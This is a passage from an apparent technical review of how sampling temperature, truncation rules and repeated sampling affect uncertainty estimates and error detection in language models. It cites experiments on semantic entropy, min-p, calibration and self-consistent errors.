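The reverse also occurred on SQuAD, where Qwen's calibration error was slightly higher at the fitted temperature (0.058 against 0.050) but its AUROC rose sharply. Qwen was right so often that its high confidence was already close to its accuracy, and raising the temperature made it underconfident. But the small drops in confidence occurred more often on wrong answers, so the higher-temperature samples would have been more useful to someone who wants to check the most doubtful 10% of answers by hand.

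In *Inv-Entropy*, Song, Ji and colleagues (2025) propose an evaluation measure that builds in the same confusion. It is the share of questions on which an uncertainty score rises with temperature, with a higher share counted as better. The measure is attractive because it can be computed without knowing the correct answers. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, semantic entropy was higher at T = 1.4 than at T = 0.3 on 26% of TriviaQA questions, 40% of Natural Questions and 78% of GSM8K maths problems.

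These figures help show how much disagreement returns, but they don't test whether it is informative. Between T = 1.0 and T = 1.4, the entropy rose on only 17% of the trivia questions and 36% of the maths problems, and some of those rises must be due to chance. In the thought experiment, disagreement rose on every question whether the effect was even or uneven, so both cases would score 100%. With an ideal error detector, disagreement would rise only on the questions the model gets wrong, so for a model that is right 70% of the time the score would be 30%. Song and colleagues read the low figures for semantic entropy as a sign that it is too coarse, since ten or so samples allow only a few distinct values. That may well be true, but a finer score that rises on every question is no more useful for finding errors.

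### Why the best temperature moves

The sweeps look contradictory as a list, but the temperatures follow the type of model fairly closely.

| Model | Task | What detected errors best | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, base | TriviaQA | T = 0.5 | Kuhn and colleagues |
| Falcon-40B, base | TriviaQA | T = 0.6 | Cecere and colleagues |
| Falcon-40B, base | SVAMP | T = 0.3 | Cecere and colleagues |
| Falcon-7B-Instruct | TriviaQA | T = 1.0, the highest tested | Cecere and colleagues |
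| Eight instruct models | Function calls | T = 1.5 better than T = 1 | Ye and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | TriviaQA | T = 1.80 better than 1 or 0.5 | Lamb and colleagues |

The base models did best at temperatures well below 1, and the instruct models at 1 or above. Sharper distributions need a higher temperature before ten samples include a competing answer, so we would expect this pattern if alignment increases the top answer's lead. No experiment in the table compares a base model with its own aligned version across a full range of temperatures. That would be the cleanest test and would also show whether the aligned model's best AUROC reaches the base model's.

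The benefit of a higher temperature also depends on how confident the models are on the task. Qwen and Llama gained most on SQuAD, where the prompt includes the passage and they are very confident. They gained little on Natural Questions, where they often lack the answer and their samples already disagree at ordinary temperatures. Models are also very confident on function calling, and a higher temperature helped there too.

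If too few samples are the obstacle, drawing more at the same temperature should raise the AUROC. It did on function calls, when Ye and colleagues went from ten samples to 30. But when Lamb and colleagues varied the number of samples for Llama from five to 25 on Natural Questions, the AUROC stayed about the same. The fitted temperature raised Llama's AUROC on that dataset by only 0.009, and lowered it from 0.739 to 0.709 when the clusters were scored another way. Raising the temperature therefore helped more on the task where extra samples also helped. Two cases are too few to establish a rule, but they support the view that a moderate increase in temperature mostly reveals differences that were already in the probabilities.

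It also suggests that raising the temperature helps only up to a point. Once the samples show those differences, a higher temperature can change the ranking only by bringing in weaker alternatives, and Ministral's decline on Natural Questions may be an example. No improvement in these experiments required a temperature above about 2.4, and the largest fitted temperatures came from one model on one dataset.

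### Choosing a temperature without labelled questions

Lamb and colleagues could find a good temperature because they had tens of thousands of questions with known answers. The temperature they found for Qwen was 1.80 on TriviaQA and 2.41 on Natural Questions, while for Ministral it was 1.18 and 1.70. They argue that fitting a single number for each new task takes little effort and resembles other adjustments developers routinely make. A user who raises the temperature without such data can't tell from the samples alone whether the setting is too low, too high or about right, because disagreement increases in every case.

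Cecere and colleagues designed Monte Carlo Temperature for this situation. It draws one answer each at temperatures of 0.1, 0.325, 0.55, 0.775 and 1.0, rather than all five at one temperature, and then computes semantic entropy or any other sample-based score from them. The low-temperature draws tend to repeat the leading answer, while the higher-temperature draws can produce others. When the model is confident, it should give the same answer at all five temperatures.

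Averaged over five uncertainty scores, the mixture fell 3.77% short of the best fixed temperature for each model and dataset. The single temperature that had worked best on other models and datasets fell 5.34% short, and a randomly chosen temperature fell 5.85% short. For semantic entropy alone, the averages work out to 3.0%, 5.1% and 6.8%, respectively. The mixture beat the temperature with the best average performance in 63% of the comparisons.

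Cecere and colleagues set a demanding standard for the mixture by using the test results to choose the best fixed temperature, so some of that temperature's advantage is luck. They conclude that the mixture is statistically on a par with it, but this overstates the mixture's performance in some cases. For Mistral-7B-Instruct on TriviaQA, semantic entropy scored 0.754 with the mixture and 0.824 at the best temperature. For Falcon-40B on the arithmetic problems, it scored 0.781 with the mixture, slightly above its score at the best fixed temperature and far above the 0.654 it scored at the temperature that had worked best elsewhere.

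A mixture of temperatures avoids the worst choices, which helps when the right temperature is unknown. But its five settings stop at 1.0, and Lamb and colleagues fitted temperatures above that in almost every case. No one has tested whether a mixture that reached 2 would work better for aligned models or would mostly add noise from its hottest draws.

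## What higher temperature and looser truncation cost in answer quality

Extra disagreement is useful only while the model still writes sensible answers, so the fifth premise sets an upper limit on the temperature. That limit depends on the length of the answer, the model's training and the truncation rule. In some experiments accuracy starts to fall before T reaches 1, and in one it holds until about T = 1.6.

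### How one bad token spoils an answer

Raising the temperature shifts probability to the tail of unlikely tokens, and their combined probability can grow quickly. Suppose one sensible token has a probability of 99.9% at T = 1, and 10,000 unsuitable tokens share the other 0.1% equally. The unsuitable tokens' combined probability rises to 1.4% at T = 1.2 and 18% at T = 1.5. The rise is slower in a real tail, where probability is less evenly spread, but the rainbow sentence showed the same pattern.

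The risk of including an unsuitable token grows with the length of the reply. If each token has probability p of being unsuitable, a reply of n tokens contains no unsuitable tokens with probability (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Chance of a bad token at each step | Clean replies, 10 tokens | Clean replies, 100 tokens | Clean replies, 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
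| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |

In the example, raising T from 1 to 1.2 cuts the share of clean 100-token replies from 90% to 23%, but the share of clean ten-token replies only from 99% to 86%. Answers of a word or two can therefore stay clean at temperatures too high for a paragraph. The highest temperature that helped in the error-detection experiments, 2.41, was on questions with very short answers.

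The formula assumes the same risk at every step, but a bad token becomes part of the text that the model is continuing and can make another bad token more likely. Du, Yang and Welleck (2025) show this in *Optimizing Temperature for Language Models with Multi-Sample Inference*. As they raised the temperature, the entropy of the next-token distribution rose slowly at first and then sharply. To check whether flattening alone caused the jump, they measured the entropy at the same temperatures on text that the model had written by always picking the top token, and it stayed low. Most of the jump must therefore come from the model continuing text that was itself sampled at high temperature.

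Du and colleagues reproduce the jump with a simple simulation. If the current chance of a bad token is p, drawing one raises the next step's chance to 1 − (1 − p)². Drawing a good token lowers it to p², but never below its starting value. With a starting value of 1%, one bad token raises the chance to 2%, and the next good token brings it back to 1%. With a starting value of 30%, one bad token raises it to 51% and a second to 76%, after which the text seldom recovers quickly. The simulation explains why quality collapses suddenly, but it can't predict the temperature at which a particular model will collapse, because they chose its settings for illustration, including ten suitable tokens and 30,000 unsuitable ones.

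### Where accuracy starts to fall

Aligned models can give short answers at temperatures up to T = 1 with almost no loss of accuracy. Grover (2025), in *Reliability Under Randomness*, asked three models to solve 240 arithmetic problems and reply with only the number, using no truncation in sampling. The instruct model Qwen2.5-3B got 11.7% right when it always picked the top token and 12.1% at T = 1. The larger instruct model Mixtral-8x7B got 30.4% and 30.3%. The base model OLMoE-7B dropped from 5.8% to 3.8%, a difference of about five problems.

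Grover attributes the other two models' stability to instruction tuning. That may be right, but OLMoE is a separate and weaker model, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of tuning. OLMoE also ignored the instruction and added extra text to nearly every answer, which gave it more chances to go wrong. The proposed remedy starts at T = 1 and raises the temperature from there.

Du and colleagues tested higher temperatures and longer answers. They ran 13 models on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 13 on MBPP, a set of short programming tasks. On MATH they graded the majority answer among 128 samples, and on MBPP they counted a task as solved if any of the 128 programs passed its tests. The table gives the temperatures at which some of these models came within two percentage points of their best accuracy.

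| Task | Model family | Base version | Instruct or fine-tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Mistral-7B | 0.3–0.7 | 0.5–0.7 |
| MATH | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.5–0.7 | 0.3–0.7 |
| MATH | DeepSeek-Math-7B | 0.5–0.7 | 0.5–1.3 |
| MATH | Llemma-7B | 0.3–0.7 | 0.7–1.5 |
| MBPP | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.5–0.9 | 0.7–1.1 |
| MBPP | DeepSeek-Coder-7B | 0.7–0.9 | 1.1–1.3 |

Models with further training for the task stayed accurate at the highest temperatures. The general-purpose instruct models did no better than their base versions on maths, and both lost accuracy above a temperature of about 0.7. Using T = 1.1 for every model, instead of each model's best temperature, lowered scores by an average of 7.2 points on MATH and 4.2 points on MBPP. The drop was smaller for programming because a task requires only one good program among 128, whereas a majority vote requires many good samples.

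Across models, lower token entropy on a task went with a higher best temperature (correlation of −0.90 on MATH and −0.78 on MBPP). This supports part of the case for raising the temperature, because although a sharper distribution needs a higher temperature before rival answers appear, it can also tolerate a higher one. If alignment had doubled every gap between token scores, including the gaps between suitable and unsuitable tokens, sampling at T = 2 would give answers as good as the base model's at T = 1. The maths results for Llama and Mistral show that general instruction tuning doesn't reliably provide this tolerance.

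Du and colleagues also propose a way to find the limit without labelled answers. They plot the logarithm of token entropy against temperature and look for the point where the curve begins to bend upwards, which they call the entropy turning point. They use that temperature for majority voting and add 0.1 for tasks where one good sample is enough. Accuracy at the chosen temperature was within two points of the best for 12 of the 13 models on MATH and 11 of 13 on MBPP. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 40 samples were enough for a good estimate.

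The turning point is the best temperature for getting answers right. The best temperature for detecting errors may be different, so the turning point is not necessarily an upper limit for that purpose. The two probably differ for short answers, since Lamb and colleagues fitted temperatures well above 1 to instruct models of similar size.

### A forecasting model from T = 0.2 to T = 2

Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) tested a much wider range of temperatures in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*. They used Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a version of Qwen3-8B that reasons before it answers and was trained with reinforcement learning to improve its forecasts. The 296 questions were about real events, such as the venue of a football match, and most came with news articles. The model gave a short answer and the probability that it was right. The researchers collected ten replies to each question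 at each of ten temperatures, for a total of 29,600.

| | T = 0.2 | T = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of replies giving the most common answer | 66% | 30% |
| Average number of different answers per question | 1.86 | 3.50 |
| Correct replies | about 37% | 33% |
| Replies with a readable answer | 100% | 92% |
| Average stated confidence | about 50% | about 50% |

For this model, agreement fell steadily over the whole temperature range, but accuracy stayed within a point of 37% until about T = 1.6. The drop after that was mostly due to formatting. If the grading counted unreadable replies as wrong, the readable ones at T = 2 were still right about 36% of the time.

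This is surprising given the compounding calculation. If the replies averaged 1,000 tokens and a single bad token ruined the format, 92% readable answers would mean fewer than one bad token in 10,000, even at T = 2. Perhaps the model usually recovers from odd tokens, or perhaps a truncation rule removed most of them. Sarfati and colleagues give the truncation settings for a separate maths experiment (top-p of 0.8 and top-k of 20) but not for this sweep, so truncation may explain some of the stability.

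They also don't report whether agreement predicted correctness at each temperature. Their calibration figures are for the confidence the model states in words. The calibration error was 0.126 at T = 0.4, 0.118 at 0.8, 0.122 at 1.2 and 0.107 at 1.6. The stated confidence stayed near 50% while the replies diverged, so we can learn little from it about the value of the disagreement.

Because accuracy stayed flat, the new disagreement may have appeared mainly on questions that the model was getting wrong, and the remedy depends on this uneven effect. Suppose the most common answer was right on 40% of the questions, and raising the temperature cut agreement from 66% to 40% on every question. On the questions where that answer was right, right answers would have fallen from 26% of all replies to 16%. Accuracy would then have dropped by ten points, unless right answers became much more common on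 the other questions.

A less encouraging possibility is that the clustering split right answers that differed only in wording, which would lower agreement without changing accuracy. The figures for T = 2 suggest that this happened to some extent. Right answers to one question should all be in one cluster, so average agreement should be at least as high as accuracy, but it was 30.1% and accuracy was 32.8%. Either the clustering separated answers that the grader accepted as equivalent, or the two percentages cover different sets of replies.

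Results for individual questions would help to separate these explanations, because an average accuracy of 37% can stay flat while some answers change from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. *From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness* (2025) proposes one such measure, a question's breaking temperature, which is the first temperature at which accuracy falls below 0.5. It compares this with the entropy of the originally correct answer at T = 0. The simplest check would be to compute the AUROC of agreement at each temperature from the 29,600 replies that Sarfati and colleagues already have.

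### Truncation as a way to keep heated text coherent

If unsuitable tokens cause the loss in quality, a truncation rule could remove them and leave the useful variety. Min-p, the best-known attempt, discards tokens whose probability is below a set fraction of the top token's, so it is stricter when the model is more confident. With a fraction of 0.1, a top token at 90% sets the cutoff at 9%, so at most one other token can pass. If the top token has 10%, the cutoff is 1% and dozens may pass.

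Nguyen and colleagues, who introduced min-p, claimed that it consistently beats existing methods on quality and diversity. They reported the clearest advantage at high temperatures, where top-p's ratings often fell more sharply.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, reanalysed the data and disagree. In the original study, people rated the quality and diversity of texts written at T = 1, 2 and 3. The first version of that study's paper left out the ratings for plain sampling, a third of the total. It also pooled all the settings into one statistical test, including one where top-p had a badly chosen cutoff. Schaeffer and colleagues ran 12 separate tests of min-p against plain sampling and top-p. Min-p was significantly better in five of them at the usual 5% level, but in only one after correcting for the number of tests.

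The difference that survived was in quality, between sampling at T = 3 and plain sampling, which is close to the situation that matters here. None of the differences in diversity survived. The result is also weaker evidence about very high temperatures than it seems, because the study truncated before applying the temperature, so a higher temperature only redistributed probability among tokens that had already passed the cutoff at T = 1.

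After this criticism, Nguyen's group ran a second study with new raters and applied temperature first, as is usual. Min-p scored highest in some high-temperature settings, but raters gave it lower scores there than at lower temperatures, for both quality and diversity.

Schaeffer and colleagues also ran a sweep on GSM8K, with nine models in base and instruct versions and 31 temperatures from 0 to 3. They compared each sampler's best score after the same number of tuning attempts. Min-p matched the others or did slightly worse. In a rerun with a different prompt format, it did better on two of 12 models.

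Someone who wants the most accurate answer has little reason to prefer min-p on this evidence. But a sampler's best score can come from a low temperature, where the truncation rule hardly matters, so comparing best scores doesn't show how well each rule preserves accuracy at T = 2. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the original data weakly suggest a benefit from min-p at high temperatures, but note that performance is meaningfully worse there than at ordinary temperatures. A user who needs high-temperature samples only to measure disagreement might still choose min-p as the option least damaging to answer quality.

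Truncation is also better at preventing gibberish than plausible mistakes. In their MATH experiment, Du and colleagues kept only the 20 most likely tokens at each step, but T = 1.1 still lowered scores by 7.2 points on average. In a calculation, a wrong digit or sign can easily rank among the top 20, so truncation doesn't remove it.

### What truncation does to the disagreement

A cutoff that removes nonsense tokens can also remove rare but real alternatives. Suppose the first token of a reply decides the answer. At T = 1, the leading answer has a probability of 94%, a second has 5%, a third has 0.5%, and 5,000 unsuitable tokens share the remaining 0.5% equally.

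| | T = 1, no truncation | T = 2, no truncation | T = 2, min-p 0.1 | T = 2, min-p 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading answer | 94% | 15% | 81% | 77% |
| First rival | 5% | 4% | 19% | 18% |
| Second rival | 0.5% | 1% | 0% | 6% |
| Unsuitable tokens | 0.5% | 80% | 0% | 0% |

In this example, doubling the temperature helps only with truncation. Without it, four draws in five are nonsense, and the first rival turns up less often than before. With min-p at 0.1, ten samples include the first rival 87% of the time, compared with 40% at T = 1.

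But the cutoff also removes the second rival completely, so no number of samples will reveal it. At T = 1, a user could still find it by drawing several hundred samples. Loosening the cutoff to a fraction of 0.05 brings the rival back without any nonsense, but only because every rival in the example is far more likely than any single unsuitable token. On the open-ended prompts that Banayeeanzade and colleagues studied, good and bad tokens were mixed in the ranking, so no cutoff can separate them.

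Truncation can help or hurt error detection. In the earlier example of two questions, the leading answer was 8 points ahead of its rival where the model was right and 5 points ahead where it was wrong. At T = 2, min-p with a fraction of 0.1 keeps only tokens within 4.6 points of the top, so it removes both rivals and the questions look identical. At T = 3, it keeps tokens within 6.9 points, so the rival remains only on the question the model gets wrong, and the contrast is better than it would be without truncation. A user who doesn't know the leads can't tell which case applies.

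The unhelpful case is more likely with aligned models, because the top token's large lead puts many alternatives outside the window. A tight nucleus has a similar effect, and it slightly raised the single-cluster rate in Liu's test. The error-detection sweeps described earlier compared temperatures, not truncation rules, so they don't show whether min-p raises or lowers AUROC.

### Separate samples for the answer and the uncertainty

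The strongest reply to concerns about these losses in quality is that they need not affect the answer the user gets. A system can generate that answer separately and raise the temperature only for the samples used to measure disagreement, as in the experiments by Farquhar's and Ye's groups.

The arrangement takes more computation because ten extra samples mean eleven replies per question, and a reasoning model has to work through the problem again in each one. Sarfati and colleagues tested a measure that needs far less computation on a 32-billion-parameter model from the same forecasting family. They forced the model to answer without reasoning, took the eight most probable answers and computed the entropy of their probabilities. After full reasoning, the model correctly answered 56% of questions in the lowest-entropy third, 39% in the middle third and 13% in the highest third.

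The forced answer gives informative disagreement without any increase in temperature and takes 50 to 70 times less computation than a full reply. But it requires access to token probabilities and the ability to write the start of the model's reply, which many commercial services don't offer.

Separate samples also create a mismatch between the answer the user receives and its uncertainty score, which come from different distributions. Suppose the low-temperature answer is A. Ten high-temperature samples might give A six times, B three times and C once, or A three times, B six times and C once. Both sets have a semantic entropy of 0.90, but the second is a much better reason to doubt A. The share of high-temperature samples that agree with A, 60% in the first set and 30% in the second, would capture the difference.

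Bad text in high-temperature samples can also distort the uncertainty score. With a 1% chance of a bad token at each step, only about four in ten 100-token replies contain no bad tokens. If those four agree and the other six are nonsense, each in its own cluster, the entropy is 1.75 out of a possible 2.30. The score then indicates high uncertainty even though the model can answer the question. Discarding unreadable samples helps with the worst cases, but a fluent reply that went wrong halfway will pass the filter.

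Longer replies accumulate more of this noise, and hard problems tend to need longer replies. The noise can therefore look like a useful signal, and AUROC could rise even if the hot samples contained no information about the answer. Since length alone predicted errors well in Liu's maths test, a test of the remedy on long answers should show that disagreement predicts errors better than token count does.

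### Which deployed models accept a temperature

Users of several current models can't raise the temperature. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 return an error if a request sets temperature, top-p or top-k to anything except the default. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 5.5 migration guide* lists sampling parameters among the settings that cause an error on that model. For Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5 migration guide* recommends leaving out all three settings and guiding the model by prompting.

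Some older Claude models are more flexible. Claude Sonnet 4.6 evidently still accepts the settings, since the release notes warn that changing them may remove the watermark from its text. Claude Haiku 4.5 accepts a temperature or a top-p value but not both, according to Anthropic's migration guide.

OpenAI's reasoning models generally don't accept sampling parameters, according to a table that users compiled in the OpenAI forum thread *Request for Compatibility Matrix*. GPT-5.2 is an exception, and accepts a temperature when its reasoning effort is set to "none". OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists effort levels from "low" to "max", and OpenAI gives the same range for GPT-6.1 Sol but adds "none" for GPT-6.1 Terra. If the GPT-5.2 rule still applies, Terra is the only one of these three newer models that would accept a temperature, and only with reasoning turned off. High-temperature samples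 drawn without reasoning would be a poor guide to errors in an answer that the model produced with reasoning.

Users can run open-weight models with any settings, and most of the experiments on the remedy used these models. On a service with a fixed temperature, users can still draw more samples. If the default is close to T = 1, drawing nearly three times as many samples might achieve much of what a moderate increase in temperature would, as in the earlier two-answer example, without making the text worse.

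## Errors that every sample repeats

A wrong answer that a model gives every time is the hardest kind to expose by raising the temperature, because ten samples at T = 1 show no sign of the error. Whether a higher temperature works depends on why the model repeats the answer.

### Three causes of a repeated error

A model may repeat an error in every sample because it learned a false belief in pretraining, for example from a misconception common in its training text. Or alignment training may have added a preference for an answer that the base model did not especially favour, perhaps because raters liked how it sounded. The base model may also have been uncertain, and alignment training may have sharpened its distribution until nearly every sample gave the most likely answer.

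Suppose each question has two possible answers, and alignment training doubles the gap between their scores. On one question, the reward also adds 8 points to the gap.

| | Lead, base model | Lead, aligned model | Ten samples disagree: base, T = 1 | Aligned, T = 1 | Aligned, T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, well known | 4 | 8 | 17% | 0.3% | 17% |
| Wrong answer, false belief | 4 | 8 | 17% | 0.3% | 17% |
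| Wrong answer, added preference | 0 | 8 | 99.8% | 0.3% | 17% |
| Wrong answer, hidden doubt | 2.5 | 5 | 55% | 6.5% | 55% |

Raising the temperature can expose an error only if the wrong answer's lead over the alternatives is smaller than the leads of right answers. Here, only the hidden doubt meets that condition. The false belief has the same lead as a fact the model has learned well, and the added preference has produced a similar lead on a question where the base model was evenly split. A weaker preference would leave a smaller lead, and raising the temperature would then expose that error too, but this would result from the weak reward rather than from the base model's uncertainty.

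Comparing the base and aligned models could distinguish the causes. If the base model also repeats the wrong answer, the error probably dates from pretraining. If the base model was divided, researchers could use the size of the change to separate sharpening from an added preference. Sharpening multiplies all leads by about the same number, which they could estimate from many questions. An added preference produces a lead well above what that number predicts. In the example, doubling the base model's lead on the third question gives 0, but the aligned model's lead is 8. Samples alone can't measure such leads, because an answer 8 points behind appears about once in 3,000 draws. The comparison therefore needs token probabilities from both models, which in practice means open-weight models.

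No study covered here sorts errors this way, but *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) provides some of the necessary data. It compares the base and instruction-tuned versions of six models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on MMLU, using the probability each model assigns to each option's letter. With the same prompt for both versions, instruction tuning raised accuracy by an average of 3.7 percentage points and calibration error from 0.06 to 0.19. Adding the usual chat format raised calibration error to 0.22.

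If the base models were well calibrated, false beliefs can't explain most of the aligned models' confident errors. Suppose an aligned model is at least 95% confident on every question but right on only 70%, so 30% of its answers are confident errors. A perfectly calibrated base model can be that confident and wrong on at most 5% of the questions, so at least five in six of the aligned model's confident errors must be on questions where the base model was less than 95% confident in the wrong answer. Real base models are not perfectly calibrated, and this reasoning doesn't apply to questions chosen because they invite misconceptions.

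Accuracy rose in all six pairs, by 0.7 to 7.5 points. Sharpening can't change which letter is most probable, so instruction tuning must have done more than sharpen. It changed the most probable answer on some questions, mostly for the better, and could have created new errors on others.

### An audit of agreement on hard science questions

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, July 2026) audits how well a model's agreement with itself predicts correctness. The data came from 53 people in a graduate computer science course, who wrote their own prompts and drew 50 samples per question at T = 1.0 from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and its smaller versions. The hard science questions came from GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level test with four options per question.

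Nobody had recorded which release of each model the course used, so Ding repeated the main comparison using known releases, with 48 questions and 20 samples per question. Ding did not report changing the temperature.

| | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of samples giving the most common answer | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Majority answers that were right | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Calibration error | 0.41 | 0.34 |
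| Rank correlation between agreement and correctness | 0.35 | 0.41 |

The larger model's answers agreed with each other more but were right no more often. Its worse calibration follows from this, because each calibration error in the table equals the average agreement minus the accuracy. With so few questions, the difference of 0.07 could be chance (95% interval −0.07 to 0.22). In the larger set of course data, the correlation was 0.20 for GPT-4.1 and 0.35 for the mini version, a gap that is harder to attribute to chance.

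A higher temperature would almost certainly reduce GPT-4.1's calibration error by reducing its agreement, but the low correlation between agreement and correctness is a more serious problem. Too few draws can't be the main reason for it, because fifty samples would miss a rival answer with a 5% share only about 8% of the time. Since the benefit of raising the temperature moderately resembles that of drawing more samples, it may be small here. The audit can't settle this because it used only one temperature. It also compared a large model with a small one, not an aligned model with its base version, so Ding leaves the cause of the extra agreement open.

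Many of the errors recurred when different people used different prompts. On 28% of the GPQA questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong (at least 80% of samples agreed and at most 30% were right) for everyone who tested the question. However, each question had only two or three testers on average, and a few questions may have the wrong answer in the key.

Some of the agreement depended more on the order of the options than on the science. When Ding shuffled the options, the mini version's accuracy fell from 0.50 to 0.29 and GPT-4.1's from 0.46 to 0.39, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. The majority answer had the same content under every ordering on only 35% of questions for the mini version and 56% for GPT-4.1. Both models also chose option D too rarely, whatever it contained. Fifty samples with the options in one order can therefore agree on an answer that the model would not choose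 in another order. Raising the temperature would not correct this bias, since it leaves the probability ranking of the options unchanged.

Ding then checked whether three Claude models made the same mistakes as GPT-4.1, using ten samples per question and no control over the temperature. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were both wrong on 15 questions and chose the same wrong option on ten of them, about twice as many as expected from each model's habits. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the same wrong option as GPT-4.1 on ten of the 14 questions they both missed. Claude Opus 4.7 did so on six of 12, which could be chance. Shared errors suggest a false belief common to the models' training data, or a faulty question, more than a preference that one company's alignment training added.

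### Studies of repeated errors

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied errors that models repeat in free-text answers. They counted an error as self-consistent if 15 samples at T = 0.5 all meant the same as the answer the model gives when it always picks the top token. They tested instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters on TriviaQA and the science test SciQ. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but self-consistent errors stayed about as common or became slightly more so. As models grow, sampling therefore fails to reveal a larger share of their errors.

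The low temperature must account for some of these errors. If a rival answer has a 10% share at T = 1, its share at T = 0.5 is only 1.2%, and 15 samples all agree 83% of the time. At T = 1 they would all agree only 21% of the time. Some of the disagreement that seems to be missing would therefore appear at T = 1, without raising the temperature further.

Tan and colleagues report that semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent errors, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 on inconsistent ones. The low scores are largely due to the definition of self-consistent errors, which selects errors on which samples agree, while semantic entropy measures disagreement. The comparison also included right answers on which samples disagreed, so the errors often had lower semantic entropy than the right answers, which can bring the AUROC below 0.5.

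Llama-3.1-70B made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. This need not conflict with the shared errors on GPQA, because Ding counted only questions that both models got wrong, and each question had just three wrong options. The Llama model is also much larger, so it must have correctly answered some of the questions that Qwen got wrong. Still, the low figure makes it unlikely that misconceptions common to all training data cause most self-consistent errors on trivia and basic science.

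In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) looked for confident errors on questions that a model can answer. They kept only questions that the model got right six times out of six, then reworded the prompt, for instance by adding a request for help or an instruction to be accurate. After the rewording, 3% to 14% of the answers became wrong. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, normally named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but said Arctic fox after an instruction to be truthful. Between 9% and 43% of these errors counted as high-certainty, depending on the model, the questions and the measure of certainty.

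These errors don't fit neatly under any of the three causes, because the model can produce the right answer but doesn't under the new wording. They show a limit of any temperature sweep, which draws all its samples from one prompt. Using semantic entropy on Natural Questions, Simhi and colleagues compared lists of high-certainty errors under different wordings and found that two lists shared only 13% to 27% of their combined questions. Rewording the question may therefore expose some errors that resampling would repeat.

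However, an error can count as "high-certainty" without being repeated in every sample. In *HACK*, about a fifth of Mistral's errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, and about a fifth of the instruct version's errors had one of at least 0.9. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025), which describes the same kind of error, also used a threshold of 0.5 in one test. If the first token decides the answer, ten samples at T = 1 will usually include a different answer even when that probability is 0.9, so ordinary sampling can produce disagreement on many of these errors.

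The evidence that alignment makes such errors more common is mixed. Measured by semantic entropy, the share of Mistral's errors made with high certainty rose from 11% in the base version to 23% in the instruct version on TriviaQA, and from 20% to 31% on Natural Questions. Measured by first-token probability, the share on Natural Questions fell from 40% to 29%. Simhi and colleagues set a separate certainty threshold for each model, so the shares are not strictly comparable.

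They were also the only ones in this group to vary the temperature. Measuring semantic entropy from samples at T = 0.5 gave similar results to T = 1, so high-certainty errors are not just a product of low temperature. But none of these studies went above T = 1, and Liu's sweep to T = 1.5 counted clusters, not errors. It is still unknown how many repeated errors would stop repeating at higher temperatures.

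### Doubt in the token scores

If a model's scores differ between right and wrong answers even when all the samples agree, the model had some uncertainty that did not appear as differences in meaning between the samples. *Semantic Energy* tests this by averaging the raw scores of the tokens in the sampled answers, before the model converts them into probabilities. A low average counts as high uncertainty.

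On questions where all five samples had the same meaning, this measure had an AUROC of 0.67 on a Chinese factual test and 0.62 on TriviaQA for Qwen3-8B, and 0.59 and 0.66 on the same tests for Baidu's ERNIE-21B-A3B. Of Qwen's unanimous answers on the Chinese test, 44% were wrong, compared with 14% to 25% for the other three combinations of model and test.

The scores therefore contain a modest signal, but raising the temperature can't necessarily recover it. Temperature affects only the gaps between scores, whereas *Semantic Energy* also uses their overall level. Suppose the two leading tokens score 20 and 12 on one question, and 14 and 6 on another. The gap is 8 points on both, so the probabilities are the same at every temperature, but the raw scores make the second question look less certain. *Semantic Energy* concedes that the usual training loss does not fix the absolute size of the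 scores, so their level is at best an indirect sign of confidence.

The paper also does not test how much of the signal comes from the gaps, for example by scoring the same answers with their ordinary probabilities. Token entropy's weak signal on Liu's single-cluster questions is better evidence of hidden uncertainty that raising the temperature could reveal, because it comes from the probabilities alone.

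Results for token probability on self-consistent errors are weaker still. Tan and colleagues found AUROCs of 0.46 to 0.63, with the Qwen models close to chance. Their test was harder because the right answers were not all unanimous, and averaging over all the tokens can dilute a difference at the token that decides the answer. But if the probabilities at that token are no more spread out on wrong answers than on right ones, raising the temperature will not produce more disagreement on the wrong ones.

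### Doubt that never reaches the scores

A model's internal state can contain information that is missing from its final scores. Tan and colleagues trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict errors from that state. On self-consistent errors, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.86 when trained and tested on the same dataset, and 0.69 to 0.79 when tested on the other dataset. In both cases, they performed much better than token probability.

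In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) found a similar gap in the instruct model Gemma 3 4B. On 1,000 trivia questions, the entropy of the first token had an AUROC of 0.70, while a probe on a middle layer reached 0.84. On 36.5% of a separate set of 2,000 questions, none of ten samples at T = 0.7 was right. The wrong answers weren't necessarily identical, so this is an upper limit on how often the model repeated one error ten times.

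Temperature acts only on the final scores, so it can't recover a distinction present only in a middle layer. Probes learn from graded answers, so some of their advantage may come from recognising the kinds of question a model gets wrong rather than from detecting doubt about the particular answer. Simhi and colleagues have more direct evidence that the model has the knowledge. They adjusted the model's internal state as it answered, which corrected 13% to 21% of errors on TriviaQA questions the model had shown it could answer, but only 5% to 7% on questions it had always got wrong.

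### Disagreement between models

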